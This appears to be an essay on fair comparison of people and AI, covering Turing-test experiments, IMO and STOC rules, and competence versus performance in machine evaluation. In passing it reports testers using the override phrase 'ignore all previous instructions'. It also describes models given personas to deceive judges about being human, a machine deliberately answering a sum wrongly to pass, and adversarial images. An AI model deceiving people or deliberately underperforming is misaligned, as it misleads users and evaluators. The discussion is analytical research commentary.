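Turing imagined questions about sonnets, sums and chess. In the five-minute rounds of Jones and Bergen's experiment, only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. The most common reasons for a verdict concerned style (27 per cent), such as a typing error, and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) similarly reports that when interrogators decided a witness was an AI, most of their reasons concerned language and social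 or emotional qualities.

Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something that any AI should know. Interrogators were also often right when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried this.

These signs don't stay reliable for long. Many of Rathi and colleagues' readers at first treated formality and good grammar as signs of a machine. Later they looked for misplaced slang and too much informality, presumably because they had come to suspect that the machines were overusing casual language.

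Most employers want a written reply to be correctly spelled, knowledgeable and complete, but in these games each of those qualities can make judges suspect a machine. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including captioning pictures and holding a conversation. In 72,191 short tests, judges had to say whether an answer came from a person or a machine. Their 2025 draft, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that how well a system passed as human hardly correlated with its scores on the usual measures of performance. In conversation, Blenderbot, an older and weaker chatbot, imitated people slightly better than ChatGPT-3.5.

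### Tests from 2026

ChatGPT 5.2 is the newest model to be tested in a full three-party test of this kind, which was conducted in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected it to fail because its training data contain much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Each of 36 participants questioned another participant and the model, then gave a final verdict on which was human. Seventeen were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. This is close to guessing, but the sample is so small that the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The experimenters also had the model match the length of the human answers, which removed one possible clue.

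Knowing Finnish did not keep the judges from mistaking the model's writing for a person's. In 23 exchanges they gave colloquial language as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in only 2 and wrong in 15. The model had written most of the colloquial answers.

Segersven and Henttonen gave the model a short description of the experiment and had it write a suitable persona instruction. The stated aim in that instruction is to seem like a believable ordinary person, rather than to seem intelligent or helpful. The persona should also be occasionally inconsistent, forget some details and avoid understanding everything too quickly. The model worked out what it takes to seem human from the description alone, although Bergen had doubted that models were good at this.

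When people compare written answers side by side, they can still pick out the machine's better than by guessing. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of answers to more than 3,800 people. The answers were to questions about short stories involving irony or deception, and each pair had one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 1.36 at picking out GPT-4's answers and 0.77 at picking out GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored 2.09 when it judged its own answers against people's. It treated typing errors as a sign of a person, and dense punctuation and repetition as signs of a machine.

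Zhao and colleagues separate two reasons why a judge may fail to tell a machine from a person. The texts may not differ, or the judge may miss the difference. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source correctly for 98 per cent of the GPT-4 pairs and 93 per cent of the GPT-5 pairs. So the difference was smaller for GPT-5 but still there, and many people missed it.

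Machines do not always make better judges, though. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. Speech is also harder for machines to imitate than typing, so Turing's use of a teleprinter makes his test easier for them to pass. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent.

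### Questions from a human life

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the imitation game is too strict to be a test of intelligence. He imagined an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. Its philosophers decide that a thing flies only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so they must conclude that helicopters don't fly.

French thought an interrogator could always expose a machine by asking for judgments that people make without knowing how. For example, the interrogator could ask the witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how good a banana split would be as medicine or a purse as a weapon. The interrogator could put the same questions to a sample of people beforehand and then see which witness gave the usual answers.

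1. People's answers depend on a vast number of unconscious associations, which they acquire by living a human life.
2. A machine that has not lived such a life will not have the same associations.
3. So an interrogator who asks enough of these questions will identify the machine, however intelligent it is.
4. So the game tests for human intelligence, shaped by a particular culture, and not for intelligence in general.

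In 2012 French gave an example that depends on having hands. If you put your palms together, fold the two middle fingers down so that their knuckles touch, and try to part each of the other pairs of fingers in turn, the ring fingers won't separate. A machine without a body could not find this out by trying it.

The best reply to premise 2 is that a computer could read about human experience. People have written a great deal about their bodies, tastes and feelings, and a language model picks up the associations from the text. French himself considered in 2012 that huge collections of data might one day let a computer answer such questions. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies for telling a model from a person. Still, some experience seems to be missing from the text, or at least from what models learn from it. Segersven and Henttonen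 mention a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

French's conclusion holds even if his prediction was too pessimistic about machines. Segersven and Henttonen also cite a study in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Nobody would take their difficulty as evidence about their intelligence. A defender of Turing can accept all this by taking Copeland's view that success in the game is some evidence of intelligence even though failure proves nothing.

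### A machine that only looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that passing an imitation test proves nothing either, because the test ignores how a machine arrives at its replies. His example is a fuller version of Shannon and McCarthy's machine with a stored reply to every input.

Suppose programmers write and store every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. When the interrogator types a first message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is over.

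1. This machine would give sensible replies to anything the interrogator typed, and so could pass.
2. It only matches text against a list. All the thinking was the programmers'.
3. A machine that only matches text against a list is not intelligent. Block gives it the intelligence of a toaster.
4. So a machine can pass without being intelligent, and whether it is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

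Copeland replied to Shannon and McCarthy that the table would be far too large, and the same objection applies to Block's machine. If the interrogator types just 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each, the machine needs replies for 10<sup>100</sup> different conversations, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Block knew this, and answered that he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a machine that is possible only in principle can refute.

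Block is right about definitions, but a test does not have to define what it tests for. A fever is good evidence of infection even though a person can have one without the other. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this reply in 2007. Any real machine that passes must produce sensible replies from something vastly more compact than a list, and that ability is much closer to what people mean by intelligence. LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which is tiny compared with 10<sup>100</sup>, so it is not Block's machine.

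I find no comparable answer to the problem that the judges are lenient. ELIZA has no giant table and little or no intelligence, yet it beat a real person in almost a quarter of the five-minute rounds.

### The *Science* proposal of August 2026

Few researchers now use the Turing test as a formal benchmark, but José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues think its focus on human likeness still influences how people talk about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Their article *The next Turing tests* (*Science*, August 2026) proposes judging AI from three standpoints instead. CHIA, the Cambridge centre where one of the authors teaches, describes these standpoints in its summary, *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

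- *Diversity* asks whether a system has the right mix of abilities, behaviour, strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. The authors reject a single ladder that leads up to human level and beyond.
- *Partnership* asks whether working with the system makes people more capable, or leaves them dependent on it and short of practice.
- *Systemicity* asks whether using the system is good for society as a whole, including people who never touch it and effects that take years to appear.

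Diversity is close to the success standard, with the role supplying the aim. The other two go further. An AI system could write flawless summaries of flood-defence reports and still do badly on partnership if the officials who rely on it forget how to read such reports. It seems right to ask about this effect, but it is separate from the quality of the summaries. The same question applies to people, since a brilliant human research assistant can make an official just as lazy. An assessor who worries about dependence only when the assistant is a machine is not judging the machine fairly.

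The proposal is more useful for deciding what to want from AI than for grading a piece of work. The "empowering" standard will need a test procedure and a score, as human likeness had, before anyone can use it to fail a system.

### Which standard fair play requires

Sometimes imitating a person is the job. Medical schools hire actors to play patients so that students can practise asking about symptoms. A machine in that role should forget dates, occasionally misuse a medical term and fail to mention something important until someone asks. If it describes its illness in perfect textbook language, it has done the job badly. Doing this task well means imitating a patient well, so fairness requires the school to judge the machine and the actor by that same standard.

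Judging AI and people by the same standard also requires giving them the same preparation. In Jones and Bergen's games, the machine was given a persona, which works like an actor's script, but the human witnesses were not, so concluding that GPT-4.5 is better than people at seeming human is a little unfair to the people. The roles, however, put the machine at a disadvantage, because it had to deceive the interrogator while the person only had to be honest. On one reading of Turing's paper, the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman, so they have the same task.

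More often, imitation is a means to something else. A tutoring program may use a friendly, human manner because students work harder with it, but its aim is to help them learn. Fairness then requires the success standard. A wrong sum in a table of sea-wall costs is a fault whoever made it, even if a person might have made the same mistake. The official also shouldn't mark down the AI system's summary just for reading like a machine's, unless the style makes it harder to use.

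Turing meant the imitation game as a way to learn about thinking, not disguise. A fair examiner should therefore not treat the wrong answer 105621 as evidence that the machine can't add, because a player who can add has a reason to get the sum wrong to pass as a person.

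## What makes two tasks the same

Fair play means applying the same standard to the same task, so an assessor has to decide when a person and a machine are doing the same task. In the flood-defence example, the ministry gave the assistant and the machine the same report and the same request. But the assistant may have had a library database to search, and the ministry may have given her the job partly to train her. Two officials can agree on all these facts but disagree about which ones matter, and therefore about whether the task was the same.

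### Four criteria

The simplest criterion is whether the tasks require the same result. A payroll clerk and a payroll program do the same task by this criterion, because both have to work out the correct pay for every employee. The human and machine witnesses in a three-party Turing test do different tasks, because only the machine has to mislead the interrogator.

Another criterion is what information the performers receive, what they may do with it and how long they have. By this criterion, Go is much the same task for a person and a program. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, a human helper entered the positions and placed its stones, but both players had the same board and the same legal moves. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, doubt that a camera and a robot arm would have made the match any fairer.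 A spelling test, however, is a different task for a child with a pencil and for a word processor with a built-in dictionary, though both must produce the same list of words.

People who care how an answer was reached decide whether two tasks are the same by comparing methods. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* discusses proofs that two AI systems wrote for a problem in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's system used the approach that the coordinator had used and expected most people to use, while Google's used a neater but less intuitive one. By this standard, only OpenAI's system did what a typical contestant does, but the coordinator expected both proofs to get full marks. Even OpenAI's system may have found its proof differently from a contestant, since a finished proof doesn't show how it was found.

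Whether two methods count as the same also depends on how much detail the description includes. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through positions on specially built hardware. In broad terms, both players looked ahead and compared positions. But no two people use the same method in every detail, so if the same task required identical methods, a teacher could never set a whole class the same sum.

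Lastly, whether two tasks are the same may depend on their purpose, or on the social act they perform. Translating a bus timetable is meant to help passengers catch the bus, whether a clerk or a program does it. A court may get the same facts from a witness and a security camera, but only the witness has testified, because she has sworn to tell the truth and can be punished for lying.

Which of these criteria an assessor should use depends on the verdict. "This article does not exist" depends only on the result. "She is the better player" also depends on the rules, "it doesn't understand multiplication" also depends on the method, and "he deserves the degree" also depends on the purpose. Two performances can therefore count as the same task for one verdict and as different tasks for another.

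### Fairness in games

Games seem the easiest place to compare people and machines, because they have explicit rules and a winner. Canaan and colleagues reviewed three decades of such contests, from backgammon to video games. They borrow from sport the idea that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. For example, it is fair for stronger competitors to have an advantage in weightlifting, but it would be unfair to give chess players different pieces based on their strength.

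They list seven respects in which a person and a program may be unequal.

- *Input*: whether both receive the same information in the same form, such as the picture on a screen.
- *Output*: whether both can take the same actions, with the same speed and precision.
- *Experience*: whether both have played for the same time and under the same conditions.
- *Knowledge*: whether both can use what others have compiled, such as a book of chess openings.
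- *Compute*: whether both have the same computing power, which is hard to measure in a brain.
- *Psychology*: whether fear, joy and fatigue affect both.
- *Common sense*: whether both know, for instance, that dragons are usually dangerous and coins usually worth having.

Most of the argument over OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, was about input and output. The program received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight as data, whereas a person must click on the units one by one. A journalist called this and the program's other advantages "basically cheating", since tournaments have disqualified people for using a programmable mouse. A later version beat the world champions in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of its competitive games during four days of public play, although one human team beat it ten times in a row.

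When people compete with each other, organisers usually regulate only input and output, for example with weight classes and bans on drugs. They treat other differences as part of a player's skill. People praise a grandmaster for staying calm and calculating further ahead, but they may think a machine with the same advantages is playing unfairly. There may be a reason for this double standard. The rules of chess developed among players whose memory and stamina lay within a human range, and a machine may be so far outside that range that the game no longer tests the same things. The organisers of robot football have a similar worry. They want to stop robots from running much faster than people, so that most people would accept that a winning robot team had won at football.

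Canaan and colleagues conclude that no comparison between a person and a program can be completely fair. Their argument comes to this:

1. A comparison is completely fair only if the two sides are equal in all seven respects.
2. To be equal in experience, psychology and common sense, a machine would need something like a human body and a human life.
3. So a person could compete on completely fair terms only with an artificial human being.

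Premise 1 sets a stricter standard than any sport does. Two human chess players never have the same experience, knowledge and nerves, so by this measure no game between people is completely fair either. The researchers' original definition is more useful because it covers only circumstances that should not affect the game. They don't dismiss the victories, and they point out that an advantage that seems unfair in a game, such as taking many actions a minute, may be exactly what is needed in a real job. They mainly object to inferring human-level intelligence from a win, and their argument against that inference is strong.

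### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Its *General Regulations* (2025) give contestants two sessions of four and a half hours on consecutive days, with three problems in each. Contestants work alone and may bring only writing and drawing instruments, such as rulers and compasses. Most of the work is writing proofs, and each solution earns up to seven points, for a maximum of 42.

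AI companies have tried the same problems under conditions that have moved closer to these.

| Entrant | Time | Help and restrictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contestants | two sessions of 4.5 hours | pen, ruler and compasses | gold medal from 35 in 2025 |
| Google, 2024 | two to three days | people translated the problems into a formal language | 28 |
| Google, 2025 | within 4.5 hours | example solutions and general tips; no tools or internet | 35 |
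| OpenAI, 2025 | two sessions of 4.5 hours | no tools or internet | 35 |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | a set limit | no human intervention | 42 |

Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, writes that Google's 2025 system took the exam under the same conditions as the contestants. The time limit was the same, but the help was not quite the same. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Google as saying that it gave the system access to a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on IMO problems to its instructions. Contestants study old solutions for years and get tips from their coaches, but they can't bring notes on either into the exam.

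Terence Tao, an IMO gold medalist, explained in 2025 why such details matter, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his explanation. Tao imagines a national team whose leader changes the format. The leader might give the six students several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks and the internet. The students might work together while the leader steers them away from dead ends. The leader might submit only the best of six solutions to each problem, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody has a good one. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these changes.

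A team that can choose its best solution can succeed far more often than any of its members. Suppose six students each have an even chance of solving a problem. If they try it independently and can recognise a correct solution, the team fails only if all six fail. The chance of that is one in 64, so the team succeeds 98 per cent of the time. The mathematician Emily Riehl writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that AI systems often work like this, generating several solutions and submitting the one they grade highest. She thinks human scores would probably improve too if contestants could do the same.

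Mowshowitz grants the objections but thinks they change little. He argues that almost all school students would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao lists, so a machine that scores 35 has done something remarkable under any of these formats. He also sees nothing unfair in running many attempts at once, since a machine can do so in real work and a person's brain fires many neurons at once. He is right if the question is whether machines can solve such problems at all. But anyone ranking a machine against a student or another machine still needs to know the conditions, and Tao was warning about such comparisons.

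In 2025 nobody outside the companies could fully check those conditions. The IMO's president cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the systems had used or whether people had been involved (AFP, 2025). Google had IMO coordinators mark its solutions, while OpenAI used three former medallists. One of the contest's graders disputes that any AI solutions were "officially graded", because consulting a few coordinators is not the same as going through the contest's own marking procedure (*IMO 2025*, 2025). The grader wants an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the conditions.

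The 2026 contest in Shanghai came closer to this. According to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. The social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that the rules prohibited any human intervention and that it submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. Its model scored the full 42 marks, and Huawei announced the same score for its own. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, notes that Xiaohongshu used the lightest model in its family. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

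Deedy Das, an investor, said he gave the 2026 problems to four other AI models and that each scored 42. With so many perfect scores, the contest can no longer show which of these systems is best, or whether any of them is better than the seven students.

The IMO's rules suggest a way to tell which help changes the task. The IMO generally refuses a contestant's request for special arrangements that could also benefit other contestants, such as extra time or a computer to write on. By this test, Google's three days in 2024 changed the task, because any student would do better with three days. Translating the problems into a formal language may not have changed it, because contestants already receive the problems in languages they can read, and most would gain nothing from a formal version if the translator added no hints.

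If a task is defined by its purpose, though, no AI system has ever taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO's aims include discovering and encouraging mathematically gifted young people and fostering friendly relations among mathematicians of all countries, and its contestants must be under an age limit. A professor who solved all six problems would not get a medal either, so refusing one to a machine is not a sign of prejudice.

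### Products and achievements

Judging a *product* means considering only the thing made, while judging an *achievement* means considering what a person did to make it, so it matters who made it, how they did it and how much help they had. For example, someone who takes a cable car up a mountain gets the same view as someone who climbs it, but hasn't achieved the same thing.

Suppose a widow receives a letter of condolence from an old friend of her husband. It recalls a fishing trip and says how much the friend will miss him. If she learns that an AI system wrote the letter and sent it without the friend's knowledge, she will probably feel that she never received a letter of condolence, even though the words are the same. The letter was supposed to express its writer's grief, and the system that wrote it wasn't grieving.

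A friend can still offer condolences in someone else's words. People send printed cards with verses by strangers, and a signature is enough to make the sentiment theirs. If the friend asks an AI system for a draft and finds that it expresses what he feels, he can send it as sincerely as a card. The system's task was to supply suitable words, as the verse writer's was, so an assessor can fairly judge both by the same standard. The friend's task was to offer condolences. If the draft gets the dead man's name wrong, the draft is faulty, but the friend who signs it without noticing has also let the widow down.

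A doctoral thesis is meant to add to knowledge and to show that its author has learned to do research, and it usually does both. If an AI system wrote the thesis, other researchers can still use a correct theorem from it, so it may contribute as much to knowledge as any other thesis. But it can't show that the student has learned anything, so a university that awards the degree for it has made a mistake even if every line is true. The flood-defence summary is usually only a product, unless the ministry set it as part of the assistant's training.

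Film awards now make a similar distinction. *Motion Picture Academy Expands International Film Eligibility* (Bahr, 2026) reports that the Academy has made its first Oscar rules about AI in performances and scripts, starting with the 2027 awards. According to CCStartup, the rules limit acting nominations to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and require screenplays to be "human-authored". Films that use AI for visual effects, sound and editing remain eligible in those categories. An audience that wants entertainment can judge a film as a product, but an acting prize honours a person's achievement. The rules for the technical prizes are harder to explain, since those prizes also honour people, but the Academy seems to think that AI helps editors do their work, whereas it replaces actors.

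### The STOC rules for 2027

Scientific conferences used to treat a good paper as evidence that its authors understood it. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that it is becoming more common for AI to do almost all the work on papers comparable in quality to those at the major theoretical computer science conferences. People can now submit a good paper without understanding it, so a conference has to decide whether it wants good papers or evidence of their authors' understanding.

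The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the conference two roles, which are to select the best papers and to let researchers meet and learn about new work. AI has made it much easier for researchers to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such a paper could be excellent, but its authors could not answer basic questions after their talk, which would defeat the purpose of meeting.

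For the 2027 conference, every submission therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and the editing, but an author must give the talk and be visible in it. The video may not correct an error or supply a missing proof. STOC also requires all authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the paper, and limits each to five submissions. Authors may use AI in the work if they disclose any substantial use. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers.

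The organisers say that they still mainly judge the paper. Yet reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct and important theorem could be rejected this way, so the talk is more than a supplement. The two statements are consistent if the paper must first pass as a product and its authors must then demonstrate an achievement, which is understanding it.

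These rules apply the same standard to everyone, because authors who have never used AI have to make a video too. But they go beyond the stated worry about unanswered questions. If the conference only wanted someone who could explain the paper, a capable AI system would be enough. STOC excludes this because it wants authors who will take responsibility for their work, and a community of people who understand it. The video is weaker evidence of understanding than an oral examination, because an author can rehearse a script written by an AI system and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. The organisers describe all these policies as experiments.

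### The argument from task difference

Someone who wants to defend diverging verdicts can appeal to differences like these. The argument is short.

1. Verdicts follow the task, so the same failure at the same task gets the same verdict.
2. A person and a machine fail in the same way, and the verdicts on them differ.
3. So the person and the machine were doing different tasks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 can be read in two ways. If it is about how people *ought* to judge, it is plausible, but the argument works only if the official's verdicts are those a fair assessor would give, which is the point in dispute. If it is about how people *do* judge, it is false of prejudiced assessors, who give different verdicts on the same task.

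The argument that AI and people get different verdicts because their tasks differ is circular if the only evidence that the tasks differ is the different verdicts. By the same reasoning, a manager who rates women's reports below identical reports by men could conclude that the women were doing a different job, and nobody would accept that.

Finding a real difference afterwards is not enough to repair the argument. Canaan and colleagues' seven headings would supply a difference between almost any person and any machine, and between most pairs of people. A defender who looks for one after seeing the verdicts is sure to find it, whether or not it influenced them. Tao's point that people credit a result differently once they know how it came about has the same weakness if someone uses it to excuse every divergence between verdicts. Tao suggests in *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI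 is within reach* that AI tools often solve hard problems by ad hoc means or brute force, so cleverness and intelligence do not go together in machines as they tend to in people. That may be a good reason for a different verdict on intelligence, but a defender still has to show that it is the reason behind a particular verdict.

### The convergence test

A defender can avoid the circle by making a prediction that could turn out wrong.

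1. Name the difference that is supposed to matter, and say beforehand which verdict it affects.
2. Remove it, either by giving the machine what the person had or by taking it away from the person, and change nothing else.
3. Show assessors the same failure under the new conditions, and tell them what the conditions were.
4. See whether the verdicts converge, meaning that the gap between them shrinks.

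Suppose the named difference is that the research assistant had the library database and the AI system didn't. When 100 officials read about the system's invented source, 60 say the system doesn't understand what a source is. When another 100 read about the assistant's invented source, 10 say this about her. The gap is 50 percentage points. New groups of the same size then read the same two summaries, but are told that both the assistant and the system had the database. If 35 now say it about the system and 15 about the assistant, the gap is 20 points, so the database accounted for 30 of the original 50 points. If the figures stay at 60 and 10, the difference in access was real but didn't affect the verdicts. With groups of this size, a change of a few points could easily be chance.

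The failure has to stay the same throughout. If the system stops inventing sources once it has the database, that is useful to know, but there are no longer two failures to compare. Experiments that equalise conditions can measure such changes in performance, whereas the convergence test measures verdicts. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, beat two professional players in private while it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides. After its developers made it move its view around the map as a person must, it lost a public match to one of the two. One match against a changed program is weak evidence that the wider view had helped it win, and it does not show whether people thought better of its play afterwards. The main criticism was of its very efficient control of many units at once, not its view of the map.

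Some differences can only be removed from the human side. Nobody can give an AI system a friendship with the dead man, but an experimenter can have a hired stranger write the letter and send it in the friend's name. If the widow minds this as much as she minds the machine's letter, she objects to the missing grief, not to the machine. If she minds the machine's letter more, the missing grief doesn't fully explain her objection. The same approach suits the thesis, because a university that rejects a thesis by a paid ghostwriter has the same reason to reject one by an AI system. Tao's imaginary team leader does this for the Olympiad by giving students the advantages a machine might have had and asking what their medals would then be worth.

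If assessors still judge the machine and the human assistant differently once the named difference is removed, the reason may be prejudice. But the person defending separate standards may also have named the wrong difference, or assessors may expect the machine's next thousand summaries to be worse than the assistant's. If nobody can say what an equal case would look like, the problem may be the concept used in the evaluation rather than the task. Still, if removing a difference doesn't change the verdicts, the defender can't keep using it to justify them.

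## Competence, performance and excuses for failure

Suppose the ministry gives its AI system access to the library database, and the invented sources stop. The earlier summary was still faulty, but the official now has reason to think the system could cite sources properly and only lacked a way to look them up. *Performance* is what a person or system actually does on one occasion. *Competence* is the capacity to do a task under fair conditions. An *auxiliary factor* is something outside the capacity being tested that causes a failure, such as a missing database, an awkward answer format or a length limit.

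Excusing a failure here means blaming it on an auxiliary factor rather than a lack of competence. People often accept such excuses from one another, as when a teacher lets a pupil who had a fever retake an exam. A fair assessor must consider them for machines too, although some will turn out to be false.

### Grammar, infants and a chimpanzee

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance in 1965 to explain why people who know a language still make mistakes in it. A native speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday", and many would stumble over "The summary the assistant the ministry hired wrote was wrong". That sentence is grammatical, but it puts one clause inside another inside a third, which strains a listener's memory. With a pencil and a minute, the listener can work it out. Someone who knows no Mandarin can't work out a Mandarin sentence this way, because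 they lack the knowledge.

Psychologists who study infants rely on the same distinction. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Experimenters therefore tested them with puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, apparently because they had expected it to fall.

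Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learnt some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak, because their vocal tracts can't explain it.

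### Firestone's three remedies

The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), asked researchers to treat machines as they already treat infants and chimpanzees. Before drawing deep conclusions from a failure, they should look for constraints that affect only one side of the comparison. He calls a comparison that allows for these constraints "species-fair". He remarks that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly score low on a test of how brain-like a system's behaviour is.

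Firestone was writing mainly about neural networks that recognise images. Some of their mistakes looked mad to people, such as labelling an overturned school bus on a wintry road a "snowplow". He suggests three remedies and gives an experiment for each.

One remedy is to give the machine human limits. An *adversarial* image is one altered to fool a network, often so slightly that people see no change. For example, a network might label a picture of an orange as a power drill, even though it still looks like an orange to people. Some researchers saw this as an "astonishing difference" in how people and machines process information. But a network receives every pixel, whereas a person looks at a screen through an imperfect eye, and some of the alterations are too small for an ordinary screen to show. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks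 and looked for alterations that still fooled them. When they altered a picture of a cat this way, it gained doglike features, and people who saw it briefly also took it for a dog. At least some of the difference between people and networks had therefore come from the eye. But the brief viewing was also a handicap, so the experiment does not show that people who can take their time are as easy to fool.

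Another remedy is to restrict people's answers in the same way as the machine's. Some networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A person would describe such a pattern as black and white bars on a swirling background, but the networks could answer only with labels from a fixed list. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and made them choose from the machine's labels. People then agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. This explains some of the odd answers as the best labels available. But people and machines can still disagree often when their agreement is above chance, and somebody who picks "crossword puzzle" from four options doesn't believe the pattern is a crossword puzzle.

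The third remedy is to fit the task to each performer. Psychologists who compare how species learn from rewards, for example, use different rewards for rats than for people. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but that their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. On the same patches, the accuracy of neural networks declined gradually, so Ullman's group concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But the group had chosen the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing the networks instead, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply. People and networks still needed different patches, so they do rely on different features, but the difference is smaller than Ullman's group had reported.

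### A gap that remained

Firestone also describes a case in which none of this closed the gap. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to answer simple questions about pairs of drawn shapes. The networks easily learnt to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when asked whether the two were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

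Blurring the networks' vision would hardly help them, since people did better despite their own blurry vision. The people and the networks had the same two answers to choose from. The drawings did not seem to suit people in particular either, because ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar tasks. Firestone therefore accepted that the difference was probably deep, but allowed that another test might reveal the ability in the networks.

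Later work supported his caution. Funke's group had already got a network to solve such problems, by what Firestone calls inefficient brute force. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some transformers, a newer type of network, could judge sameness almost perfectly after suitable training, even in images unlike those used in that training. Kim's result still shows that certain networks learnt the relation badly under certain training, but it no longer supports the broader claim that neural networks cannot learn it.

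### Two biases about language models

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) extend Firestone's argument to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. Psychologists watch for students who perform well without competence because they cheat, and for competent students who perform badly because they are anxious. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models infer incompetence from failure but won't infer competence from success. This is a fair criticism of many sceptics, but the companies that sell the models readily infer ability from a high score.

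They call the first bias *auxiliary oversight*, which means ignoring the possibility that an auxiliary factor, such as an extra demand in the test, caused a model's failure. For example, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank wanted to know whether language models are sensitive to grammar. They could ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or they could look up which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The probabilities often revealed more grammatical ability than the answers did. Answering requires the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar, and many people who speak well are bad at that.

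A model may also be unable to do enough computation before it answers. Letting it write out intermediate steps is rather like giving a person pen and paper for a sum they would otherwise do in their head. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, in which something was too big and larger jars were needed. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

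Finally, two processes inside a model can interfere with each other. Researchers have trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. Such a network can learn a general method while answers it memorised earlier still cause some errors. Further training removes the memorised answers, and accuracy rises even though the network had already learned the method.

The second bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model isn't really competent if it succeeds by a method unlike the human one. Millière and Rathkopf think the important question is whether the method is general. Of the two children who both know that seven times eight is 56, the one who learnt the table by heart will be stuck at 13 times 17. That failure to generalise is a better reason to doubt the child's multiplication than the use of a table. Some linguists, by contrast, define knowledge of grammar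 by the mental machinery they believe people have. On that definition a language model lacks the knowledge however well it performs, and no experiment could show otherwise.

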